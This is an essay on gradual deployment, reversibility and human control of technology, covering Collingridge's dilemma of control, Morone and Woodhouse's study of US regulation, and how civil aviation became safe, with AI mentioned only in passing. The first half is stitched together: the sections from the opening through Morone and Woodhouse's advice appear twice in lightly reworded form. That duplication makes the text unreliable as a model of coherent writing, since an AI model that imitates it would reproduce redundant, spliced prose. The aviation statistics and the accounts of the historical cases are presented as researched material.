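# Slow technology and human control: historical cases and whether their lessons apply to AI

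## Why small steps and reversibility are thought to keep technology under control

Gradual deployment means extending a technology's use in steps and observing each step before allowing the next. A technology is reversible if people can withdraw or change it after harm appears without excessive expense or disruption. Many writers on technology policy hold that these two properties help explain why some powerful and dangerous technologies have stayed under human control. Civil aviation is the usual example. Artificial intelligence has brought new attention to this view. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether they can introduce AI in the same way and how much they can learn from the older cases.

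In this debate, a technology is "under human control" if people with authority over it can learn of its harms in time and can change, limit or stop it. This is a weaker requirement than safety. Cars kill many people every year, but they are under control in this sense because governments count the deaths and can lower speed limits or order recalls. A chemical with no known victims may be out of control if nobody has checked whether it harms people. "Slow technology" here means technology that people introduce gradually, though designers also use the phrase for devices that encourage reflection.

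### The argument in four premises

The argument for small steps has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harms of a new technology.
2. Harms that nobody foresaw show up when people use it.
3. If use grows in small steps, a harm shows up while the damage is still small.
4. If the technology is reversible, people who have seen the harm can act on what they have learned.

Therefore a technology that people introduce gradually and keep reversible will tend to stay under their control.

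*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) recounts that beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after inorganic insecticides came into use in the 1870s. Orchardists were sceptical at first, but they paid attention because they needed the bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists then netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it in the usual way, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly complied. Intelligent trial and error means deliberately learning from mistakes in this way, while keeping each mistake small, quick to detect and easy to correct.

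Small steps and reversibility are separate safeguards, and a technology can have one without the other. A firm that buries toxic waste at a single site has taken a small step, but if the waste reaches an aquifer, the water may take centuries to recover. A phone app can reach a million people in a week, but its maker can still withdraw it.

The second premise needs the most care. Harms do show up in use, but the argument works only if they show up before the next few steps are taken. The feedback lag, which is the time between an error and clear evidence of it, is decades long for some technologies. The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that the people who learn of a harm have no power to act on it. The whole argument also assumes that people will still be able to respond after the first serious error, which some writers on AI deny.

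### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the standard account of why technology is hard to control, known as the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats the example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but no one could anticipate the air pollution or the drain on non-renewable resources. Now the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing much else.

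Collingridge thought it hopeless to escape the dilemma through better prediction, as most earlier attempts had tried to do. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as a normal part of human thinking, and he held that people choose between new technologies in ignorance, unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He asked instead how a mature technology could stay easy to change, and his answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By this he meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, where the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and where they can undo it quickly and cheaply. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

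In practice, the advice is to build many small units rather than a few very large ones, and to prefer low fixed costs to high ones, because the owner of an expensive plant loses the whole investment if the plant turns out to be a mistake. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility means giving up some economies of scale.

He named four things that make a technology hard to change.

- **Entrenchment** is the growth of investment, habits and interests around a technology. Other technologies adapt to it as well, so that changing one means changing many.
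- **Competition** between firms or countries narrows the range of options. Rivals race to perfect the same design, and nobody can afford to explore a different one.
- **Long lead times** delay the lesson. If a plant takes ten years to build, its owners may have ordered several more before the first one runs.
- **Large scale** brings big units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which make a correction slower and dearer.

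*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the projects in which Collingridge looked for signs of large scale: system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. It also describes a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build big power stations to be safe. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful. The forecast then looks correct, so the planners see no sign of their error and build again.

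Long lead times are a form of slowness that makes control worse. A dam may take fifteen years to build, but its builders are taking one very large step and learn almost nothing from use before it is finished. Gradual deployment requires observation between steps, which delay alone does not provide.

Croy makes a good objection to the remedy, which is that correctability costs money and somebody must decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody expected the pollution. If ignorance is as deep as Collingridge supposed, engineers can't use his advice to decide how much flexibility to build in. Future mistakes might also be rare or trivial, in which case the money is wasted, and an urgent goal such as a cure for AIDS may justify a less flexible path. Croy ends with the more modest rule that some of the options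 under development should always be easy to correct. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

Later experience supports Croy on that last point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and then reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The tension is real but less severe than its strongest version implies. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through smoke, waste or known poisons, so regulators can often predict the harm even when the technology is new. Most of the big successes in the article are of this kind. Regulators typically fell behind and then caught up, which counts as success only where the environment can tolerate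 the delay. They did much worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with technologies whose effects depend on how people use them, and with broad, loosely defined fields. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

### Why the United States had no catastrophe

Collingridge had explained why control of technology should fail. Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had nonetheless caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite several close calls. They defined severe threats as those that could kill thousands of people a year, and they left out weapons and other countries. Both were political scientists who had worked at Yale for Charles Lindblom, known for his account of policy-making as "muddling through" in small adjustments. Collingridge had also drawn on Lindblom. Morone and Woodhouse's book first appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl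 accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as Lowrance noted in his review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*.

They began by assuming that American regulators had done their job badly, and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process in five cases.

| Case | Main protection by the mid-1980s | Main source of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Screening before sale, after decades with few restrictions | Damage to crops, wildlife and workers; later, laboratory tests |
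| Nuclear power | Containment buildings, then systems to prevent core melts | Small-scale tests and reactor mishaps |
| Recombinant DNA research | What remained of the 1970s containment rules, after regulators had dropped most of them and all the bans | Worst-case experiments and routine work |
| Threats to the ozone layer | A US ban on most fluorocarbon aerosol sprays | Scientific theory and computer models |
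| The greenhouse effect | None beyond research | Computer models and monitoring |

Five strategies recurred across these cases. Regulators protected against the worst outcome first, to keep errors from becoming disasters. They erred on the side of caution, often by making a technology's promoter prove it safe. They tested for hazards ahead of time, learned from mishaps, and set priorities because there were more risks than they could study. Morone and Woodhouse combined these strategies into one procedure, in which regulators start with tight precautions, use tests and experience to reduce uncertainty, then loosen or tighten the precautions according to the results. No case followed the procedure completely, but the regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest.

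The two authors attributed the good record to sensible regulation, but also to luck, improvised fixes and harms that had not yet arrived. Five cases cannot separate these causes. The greenhouse case adds almost nothing to the evidence for good regulation, because no government had acted. The question was also limited to catastrophes in the United States, which excludes the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant run by the American company Union Carbide in Bhopal, India, that killed at least two thousand people. Of the five strategies, the authors judged learning from experience the least developed, because regulators mostly waited for errors to turn up.

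Morone and Woodhouse also described situations in which trial and error fails. Some trials are global and put billions of people at risk at once. Some errors are irreversible, such as the extinction of a species on which a food chain depends. Feedback may also come very late. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. They concluded that trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are bearably mild and people get intelligible feedback fairly soon.

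Where the conditions don't hold, they advised creating them artificially. If an error could be disastrous, they advised containing it first and experimenting afterwards. If feedback is slow, they advised trying several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued different methods of enriching uranium in parallel because it had no time to wait for one to fail. The logic of the first piece of advice seems stronger to me, though containment is often impossible, as they say of the atmosphere. The second helps people choose between methods when they can soon tell whether each one works. It does little about slow poisons, because testing five pesticides side by side does not make the cancers appear any sooner.

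## Why small steps and reversibility are thought to keep technology under control

Gradual deployment means extending a technology's use in steps and observing each step before allowing the next. A technology is reversible when people can withdraw or change it after harm appears without too much expense or disruption. Many writers on technology policy hold that these two properties help explain why some powerful and dangerous technologies have stayed under human control. Civil aviation is the usual example. Artificial intelligence has brought this view new attention, as researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether they can introduce AI in the same way and how much they can learn from the older cases.

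In this debate, a technology is "under human control" if people with authority over it can learn of its harms in time and can change, limit or stop it. This is a weaker requirement than safety. Cars kill many people every year, but they are under control in this sense because governments count the deaths and can lower speed limits or order a recall. A chemical with no known victims may be out of control if nobody has looked for any. "Slow technology" here means technology that people introduce gradually, though designers also use the phrase for devices that encourage reflection.

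### The argument in four premises

The argument for small steps has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harms of a new technology.
2. Harms that nobody foresaw show up when people use it.
3. If use grows in small steps, a harm shows up while the damage is still small.
4. If the technology is reversible, people who have seen the harm can act on what they have learned.

Therefore a technology that people introduce gradually and keep reversible will tend to stay under their control.

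Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give an early example in *Averting Catastrophe*. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after inorganic insecticides came into use in the 1870s. People were sceptical at first, but they took the complaint seriously because orchardists needed the bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it in the usual way, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly complied. Doing this deliberately is called intelligent trial and error, which means learning from mistakes while keeping each one small, quick to detect and easy to correct.

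Small steps and reversibility serve different purposes, and a technology can have one without the other. Burying toxic waste at a single site is a small step, but if the waste reaches an aquifer, the water may take centuries to recover. A phone app can reach a million people in a week, and its maker can still withdraw it.

The second premise, that harms show up in use, is true but needs the most care, because the argument works only if they show up before many more steps are taken. The feedback lag, which is the time between an error and clear evidence of it, runs to decades for some technologies. The fourth premise is incomplete because the people who learn of a harm may have no power to act on it. The whole argument also assumes that people will still be able to respond after the first serious error, which some writers on AI deny.

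### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the problem its standard form, the dilemma of control. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats the example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but no one could anticipate the air pollution or the drain on non-renewable resources. Now the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing much else.

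Most attempts to escape the dilemma had concentrated on better prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as a normal part of human thinking, and he held that people choose between new technologies without being able to list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. So he asked how a mature technology could stay easy to change, and his answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. These are decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

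In practice, the advice is to build many small units rather than a few very large ones and to keep fixed costs low, because the owner of an expensive plant loses the whole investment if the plant turns out to be a mistake. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility means giving up some economies of scale.

He traced inflexibility to four sources. Entrenchment occurs as investment, habits and interests grow around a technology and other technologies adapt to it, so that changing one means changing many. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options because rivals race to perfect the same design and neglect the alternatives. Long lead times delay learning. If a plant takes ten years to build, its owners may have ordered several more before the first one runs. Large scale brings big units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which make correction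 slower and more expensive.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 critical review by Genus and Stirling, lists the projects that Collingridge examined for signs of large scale: system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. It also describes a trap that he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build big power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, so nobody can learn from the error, and the planners build again.

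Long lead times are a form of slowness that makes control worse. A dam may take fifteen years to finish, but it is still one very large step, and its builders learn almost nothing from use along the way. Gradual deployment requires observation between steps, which delay alone does not provide.

Croy raises a good objection to the remedy, which is that correctability costs money and somebody must decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody expected the pollution. If ignorance is as deep as Collingridge supposed, an engineer who takes his advice cannot tell how much flexibility to build in. The mistakes to come might also be rare or trivial, and then the money would be wasted. An urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, may justify a less flexible path. Croy ends with a more modest rule, that some of the options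 under development should always be easy to correct. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

Later experience supports Croy on that last point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The tension proved real but less severe than its starkest version implies. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through smoke, waste or known poisons, so regulators can often predict the harm even when the technology is new. Most of the big successes in the article are of this kind. Regulators typically fell behind and then caught up, which counts as success only where the environment can tolerate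 the delay. They did much worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with technologies whose effects depend on how people choose to use them, and with broad, loosely defined fields, where the article places artificial intelligence.

### Why the United States had no catastrophe

Collingridge had explained why control should fail, but Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. Both were political scientists who had worked at Yale for Charles Lindblom, known for his account of policy-making as "muddling through" in small adjustments. Collingridge had drawn on Lindblom too. Lowrance noted in a review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, that their book first appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Morone and Woodhouse studied threats that could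 kill thousands of people a year, and left out weapons and other countries.

They began by assuming that American regulators had done their job badly, but were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process in five cases.

| Case | Main protection by the mid-1980s | Main source of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Screening before sale, after decades with few restrictions | Damage to crops, wildlife and workers; later, laboratory tests |
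| Nuclear power | Containment buildings, then systems to prevent core melts | Small-scale tests and reactor mishaps |
| Recombinant DNA research | What remained of the 1970s containment rules, after regulators had dropped most of them and all the bans | Worst-case experiments and routine work |
| Threats to the ozone layer | A US ban on most fluorocarbon aerosol sprays | Scientific theory and computer models |
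| The greenhouse effect | None beyond research | Computer models and monitoring |

Five strategies recurred across these cases. Regulators protected against the worst outcome first, so that an error could not grow into a disaster. They erred on the side of caution, often by making the promoter of a technology prove it safe. They tested for hazards in advance, learned from mishaps, and prioritized risks because they could not study them all. Morone and Woodhouse combined these strategies into one procedure, in which regulators start with tight precautions, use tests and experience to reduce uncertainty, then loosen or tighten the precautions according to the results. No case followed the procedure completely. The regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest.

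The two authors credited the good record to sensible regulation, but also to luck, improvised fixes and harms that had not yet arrived, and the five cases cannot show how much each contributed. The greenhouse case is no evidence for good regulation, because no government had acted. The record also excludes deaths abroad, because the authors asked only about catastrophes in the United States. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by the American company Union Carbide, killed at least two thousand people. Of the five strategies, the authors judged learning from experience the least developed, because regulators too often just waited for errors to turn up.

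Morone and Woodhouse also described when trial and error fails. Some trials put billions of people around the world at risk at once. Some errors are irreversible, such as the extinction of a species on which a food chain depends. Feedback may also come very late. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. They concluded that trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are mild enough to bear and people get intelligible feedback fairly soon.

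Where the conditions are missing, they advised creating them artificially. If an error could be disastrous, they recommended containing it first and experimenting afterwards, and if feedback is slow, trying several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of uranium enrichment in parallel because it had no time to try them one by one. Parallel trials help people choose between methods when results come quickly, but they do little about slow poisons, since testing five pesticides side by side does not make the cancers appear any sooner. Containment is the sounder advice, but it is impossible for a gas that is already in the atmosphere.

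### Three speeds

Much of the argument about slow technology conflates three speeds. The first is how fast new versions of a technology gain abilities the old ones lacked. The second is how fast the technology spreads to more users and uses. The third is how fast its overseers, including regulators, scientists, courts and company staff, can notice a harm, confirm it and trace its cause.

Suppose a new roof sealant goes into 1,000 houses a year, which is slow for a building product. Its vapour damages the liver, but only after fifteen years, and doctors need another five to find the cause. By then 20,000 houses contain it. A rival sealant goes into 20,000 houses a year, but it gives people headaches within days, and the safety authority halts sales after a month, when fewer than 1,700 houses contain it. At a steady rate of sales, the number of affected houses when the harm is discovered is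 the rate multiplied by the feedback lag, the time between the first sales and the discovery. Halving the sales of the first sealant would still leave 10,000 affected houses, whereas an animal test that revealed the liver damage in two years would leave 2,000.

Improving a technology also makes it harder for overseers to learn from service experience, the record of how the technology has performed in real use, because that record covers only the versions people have already used. If a maker changes a product's formula every year, evidence that takes twenty years to emerge will be about a version that stopped being sold long ago.

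Overseers also slow down when they have too much to watch. Morone and Woodhouse counted more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States, of which scientists had adequately tested about two thousand to see whether they cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had enough staff to closely examine a few dozen pesticide chemicals a year. Even if each chemical had spread slowly, there would still have been too many for regulators to keep up with. Demos Helsinki, a think tank, therefore rejects the choice between slower technology and faster government and recommends early and frequent contact between the two, with constant testing. This approach is meant to shorten the lag in oversight, and it will work best for harms that tests can reveal early.

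### Who learns, and who can act

Discovering harm quickly is of little use if the people who discover it do not control the technology. In 1975, as Morone and Woodhouse relate, workers at a chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, turned out to have brain and liver disorders from the pesticide kepone. The workers had the clearest evidence of harm, in their own bodies, but they did not run the plant. Investigators then discovered that the plant had been illegally discharging dangerous waste into the James River for three years.

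Genus and Stirling find Collingridge weakest on how to give the public more say over technology, which he wanted to do. He saw some of the obstacles clearly. Experts tend to serve the large organisations that pay them, official secrecy protects doubtful facts from criticism, and good trial and error requires interest groups that share power, each with a veto. But he did not explain how to identify the affected people in advance, how to bring them into decisions, or how they could prevail against richer and better-connected opponents. Genus and Stirling add that later work on responsible innovation, which cites him constantly, has not solved these problems either.

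They have two other complaints. The word "control" suggests an operator at a machine, but decisions about technology usually come out of a struggle between interests. A preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand fast and sweeping action. They concede that small steps can add up to a large change, but this does not fully resolve the tension.

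Much of Collingridge's thinking survives these criticisms. Genus and Stirling keep his views that error is unavoidable, that old and entrenched technologies should be watched as closely as new ones, and that open disagreement among experts is healthy. Above all, they keep his practice of judging a technology by qualities it has now, such as openness and reversibility, rather than by forecasts of where it will lead. Croy's objection still stands, since deciding how much to give up for reversibility requires some forecast. But people can ask of any technology in use today how long a correction would take, what it would cost and who has the power to order it.

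## How civil aviation became safe

In 1929 commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, now counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. People who want to introduce technology gradually often start from this record, which supports much of their case. But airliners became safe in an unusual way, through thousands of small corrections to one basic design, many of them made only after people had died.

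### Laws that followed crashes

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 was the first American law to regulate civil flying. Aircraft makers and airlines wanted federal rules because accidents were frightening off customers and investors, though no single crash prompted the law. The Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft as fit to fly and investigate accidents.

In March 1931 the wooden wing of a Fokker airliner broke in flight over Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. Until then, the Department of Commerce had kept its findings about crashes private. Under pressure from the press, officials discussed the cause publicly and grounded aircraft of the same type until mechanics had inspected the wings.

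Four years later an airliner low on fuel crashed in fog in Missouri, and Senator Bronson Cutting was among the dead. The Department of Commerce, which ran the radio navigation aids on the route, investigated the crash and blamed the airline. A Senate committee blamed the department. Congress then passed the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which moved regulation to a new agency and gave accident investigation to a separate Air Safety Board. President Roosevelt folded the board into another agency two years later, and investigators did not gain full independence until 1975.

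On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, killing all 128 people on board. In the spring of 1958 military jets collided with two more airliners. That August Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the Federal Aviation Agency (renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, in 1967) and put it in charge of the airspace that civil and military pilots shared.

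Most of these reforms followed a pattern that Morone and Woodhouse criticised in other fields: regulators waited for errors to turn up. Waiting was tolerable in aviation because each error destroyed one or two aircraft and left wreckage for investigators to examine. The failures were also apparent immediately, unlike harms to health that can take twenty years of medical statistics to detect.

### How regulators find and correct mistakes

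Before a new model of airliner may carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design. This process, called type certification, takes hundreds of specialists several years. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply to amend the old certificate, and then mainly has to show that the changed parts meet the requirements. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf.

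After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause. It cannot change a rule or ground an aircraft, only recommend that the FAA do so. Because its investigators don't write the rules, they are free to conclude that the rules were wrong, which the Department of Commerce was reluctant to do in 1935.

Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so regulators also collect reports of near misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misread a chart, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, NASA removes their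 names, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it cannot punish anyone. The system shortens the feedback lag, since several crews will usually misread a dangerous chart before one crashes.

The FAA can order airlines to repair a fault by a set date, or it can ground a whole type of aircraft. It grounded the DC-10 for 37 days in 1979, after an engine broke away from the wing of one in Chicago and 273 people died. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 for about three months after batteries overheated on two aircraft, although nobody had been seriously hurt. Grounding costs airlines and manufacturers a great deal, but it is bearable for everyone else because airlines can move passengers to other types of aircraft. Grounding a type that most flights depended on would be much harder.

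### The accident record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk that someone who boards a commercial flight will die on it. MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* that their figures cover accidents and deliberate attacks worldwide.

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
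| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade, and by the end of the series it was 39 times lower than at the start.

Fatal accidents per flight have fallen too. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets in 2016–2025. The rate per departure was 60% lower than in the previous decade, while departures rose by 22%. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights for 2005 and 0.09 for 2025.

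Both manufacturers' 2025 figures leave out the Air India Boeing 787 crash in June of that year because investigators have not yet settled its cause. The aircraft crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) includes it as the worst accident of the year. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights, and adding this one would raise its rate from 0.09 to 0.11 per million. That is still very low, but neither manufacturer's totals show that 2025 was a bad year for deaths. IATA, which includes propeller aircraft, counts eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board.

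Aircraft design accounts for only part of this record. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records and found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the worst group as in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so much of that gap must come from training, maintenance, airports and oversight. Boeing's summary assigns each fatal accident one main category. Of the 31 in the last decade, it lists only five under system or component failure, compared with six under runway excursions and six under loss of control in flight. The categories are crude, though, and the five do not include the 2018 Lion Air crash, in which a badly designed system played a central part.

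### Why tests cannot prove a jetliner safe

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, has examined how regulators can know that a new airliner is safe before anyone has flown in it. People normally measure reliability after the fact, as when an army counts how often its rifles jam. Aviation regulators have to predict it, because they cannot wait for crashes. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to fail, on average, no more than once in a billion flight hours.

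Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, first explains why tests cannot show this. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years. A laboratory running 1,000 copies of a system side by side would still need 114 years without a single failure, and the aircraft would be obsolete by then.

Engineers try to close the gap with redundancy, fitting spare parts that take over when others fail. Suppose a unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period. If two such units fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. Engineers can establish the first number by laboratory testing and calculate the second from it.

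The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which they were not. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines only after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps, power sources and fluid. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer ran the same software, and the two shut down within a few milliseconds of each other.

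To measure how often two units fail together, engineers would have to test the pair as a single system, which would again take 114,000 years. Redundancy also requires a device to detect which unit has failed and switch to the other, and that device can fail too. Engineers can't simply duplicate it, because the duplicates would need another device to choose between them.

Even an ordinary test leaves doubt about how well it matches real flying. To certify an engine, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed. These arguments matter little for most machines, because a small error in a test leads to a small error in the prediction. They matter more when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, because any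 rare condition the testers left out could cause that failure.

Airlines have flown many jetliner models for so many hours that their records now show how safe those models are, and for most modern types the predictions were about right. The paradox in Downer's title is that the points above would imply nobody can make such predictions.

### Small corrections to a stable design

Downer argues that, in practice, regulators judge a new model by the performance of earlier aircraft rather than by the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new model will be about as safe as the old ones. The documents describe a prediction from first principles, but the FAA's confidence comes from service experience, much like the army's confidence in its rifles.

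This works only if manufacturers keep new aircraft very similar to old ones, a practice Downer calls design stability. They have refined the same basic airframe for about seventy years and have rejected shapes that promised to fly further on less fuel. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, both offered large weight savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

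Regulators can use service experience to measure how dangerous an aircraft is, but to make it safer, engineers must also find out why it fails and change the design. These changes are often small and specific, such as the treatment of a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and many would be useless if the next model had a different structure. A stable design therefore helps people improve an aircraft as well as predict its reliability.

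The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is the best example of what tests can miss. It entered service in Britain in 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and two more over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. After the January crash, engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and the Comet returned to service about two weeks before the April crash. The authorities then withdrew its certificate. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as happens on every flight, until the metal split. Fatigue cracks had started near the corners of openings in the cabin, where stress was highest.

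De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, whereas the two aircraft lost in 1954 had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. But the engineers had first overloaded the same cabin to check its strength, which slightly stretched the metal at the weakest points and made the cabin more resistant to fatigue than the ones in service. Nobody had thought the order of the tests mattered. Downer traces the rounded windows on every airliner since to these crashes.

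Later engineers knew about metal fatigue but could still be wrong about it. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its roof at 24,000 feet in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, so that any crack would open a small flap and let the air out harmlessly. On this aircraft, salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal, and the straps failed to contain the resulting cracks. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because engineers held a reasonable but false belief. He expects more of them in highly innovative machines. Such accidents are also worth investigating, because the same false belief will cause another accident if nobody corrects it.

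Airbus's figures suggest that innovation made flying safer, which seems at first to contradict Downer. Over the last ten years, the fourth generation of jets, which have fly-by-wire controls, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third generation. Accidents from loss of control fell by 91% between those two generations. Airbus has an interest in that conclusion, since its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. The comparison is also uneven because the older jets more often carry cargo. Still, the drop is large, and protection against stalls and extreme manoeuvres is a plausible reason for it. Downer can reply that air forces had tried fly-by-wire first and that airlines adopted it one model at a time.

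Other researchers have found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as radical, and Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. But he offers no measure of how much change is too much, and if every successful change is judged afterwards to have been small, no evidence could count against design stability as an explanation. The general claim that regulators depend on past service is convincing, but it does little to help them decide whether a particular new feature is minor.

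### One crash in a short career

Concorde broke more sharply with the standard design than any other airliner. It cruised at about 1,350 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other jets. That speed required a new wing shape, which forced the aircraft to land at a steep angle. It therefore needed unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. Friction with the air heated the skin, so it also needed special alloys. Only 14 entered service. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed on take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. It was the type's only fatal accident in 27 years, and many people remember Concorde as very safe.

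Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights, but British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 for British Airways' flights alone, and Air France flew the rest. AirDisaster.Com's *Statistics* lists 80,000, which is more plausible.

| Aircraft | Fatal events | Flights | Fatal events per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, Downer's count | 1 | 50,000 | 20 |
| Concorde, AirDisaster.Com's count | 1 | 80,000 | 12.5 |
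| Boeing 737 | 47 | 76 million | 0.62 |

Based on the higher count of flights, Concorde's accident rate was about twenty times that of the 737. Downer compares Concorde with 232 million 737 flights over the same years, which must be too many. Boeing's accident counts and rates imply about 280 million flights for all versions of the 737 combined up to the end of 2025, roughly half of them by versions that flew mostly after Concorde retired. The mistake does not affect his argument, which depends on the rate.

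A single crash is weak evidence, though. If Concorde had been exactly as safe as the 737, it would have had about a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident in 80,000 flights. So it was probably more dangerous, but it may have just been unlucky. Its perfect record before the crash, over a quarter of a century, had also shown very little about its safety, because it had made so few flights. An airliner ten times as dangerous as the 737 would have had about a 60% chance of flying 80,000 times without a fatal accident.

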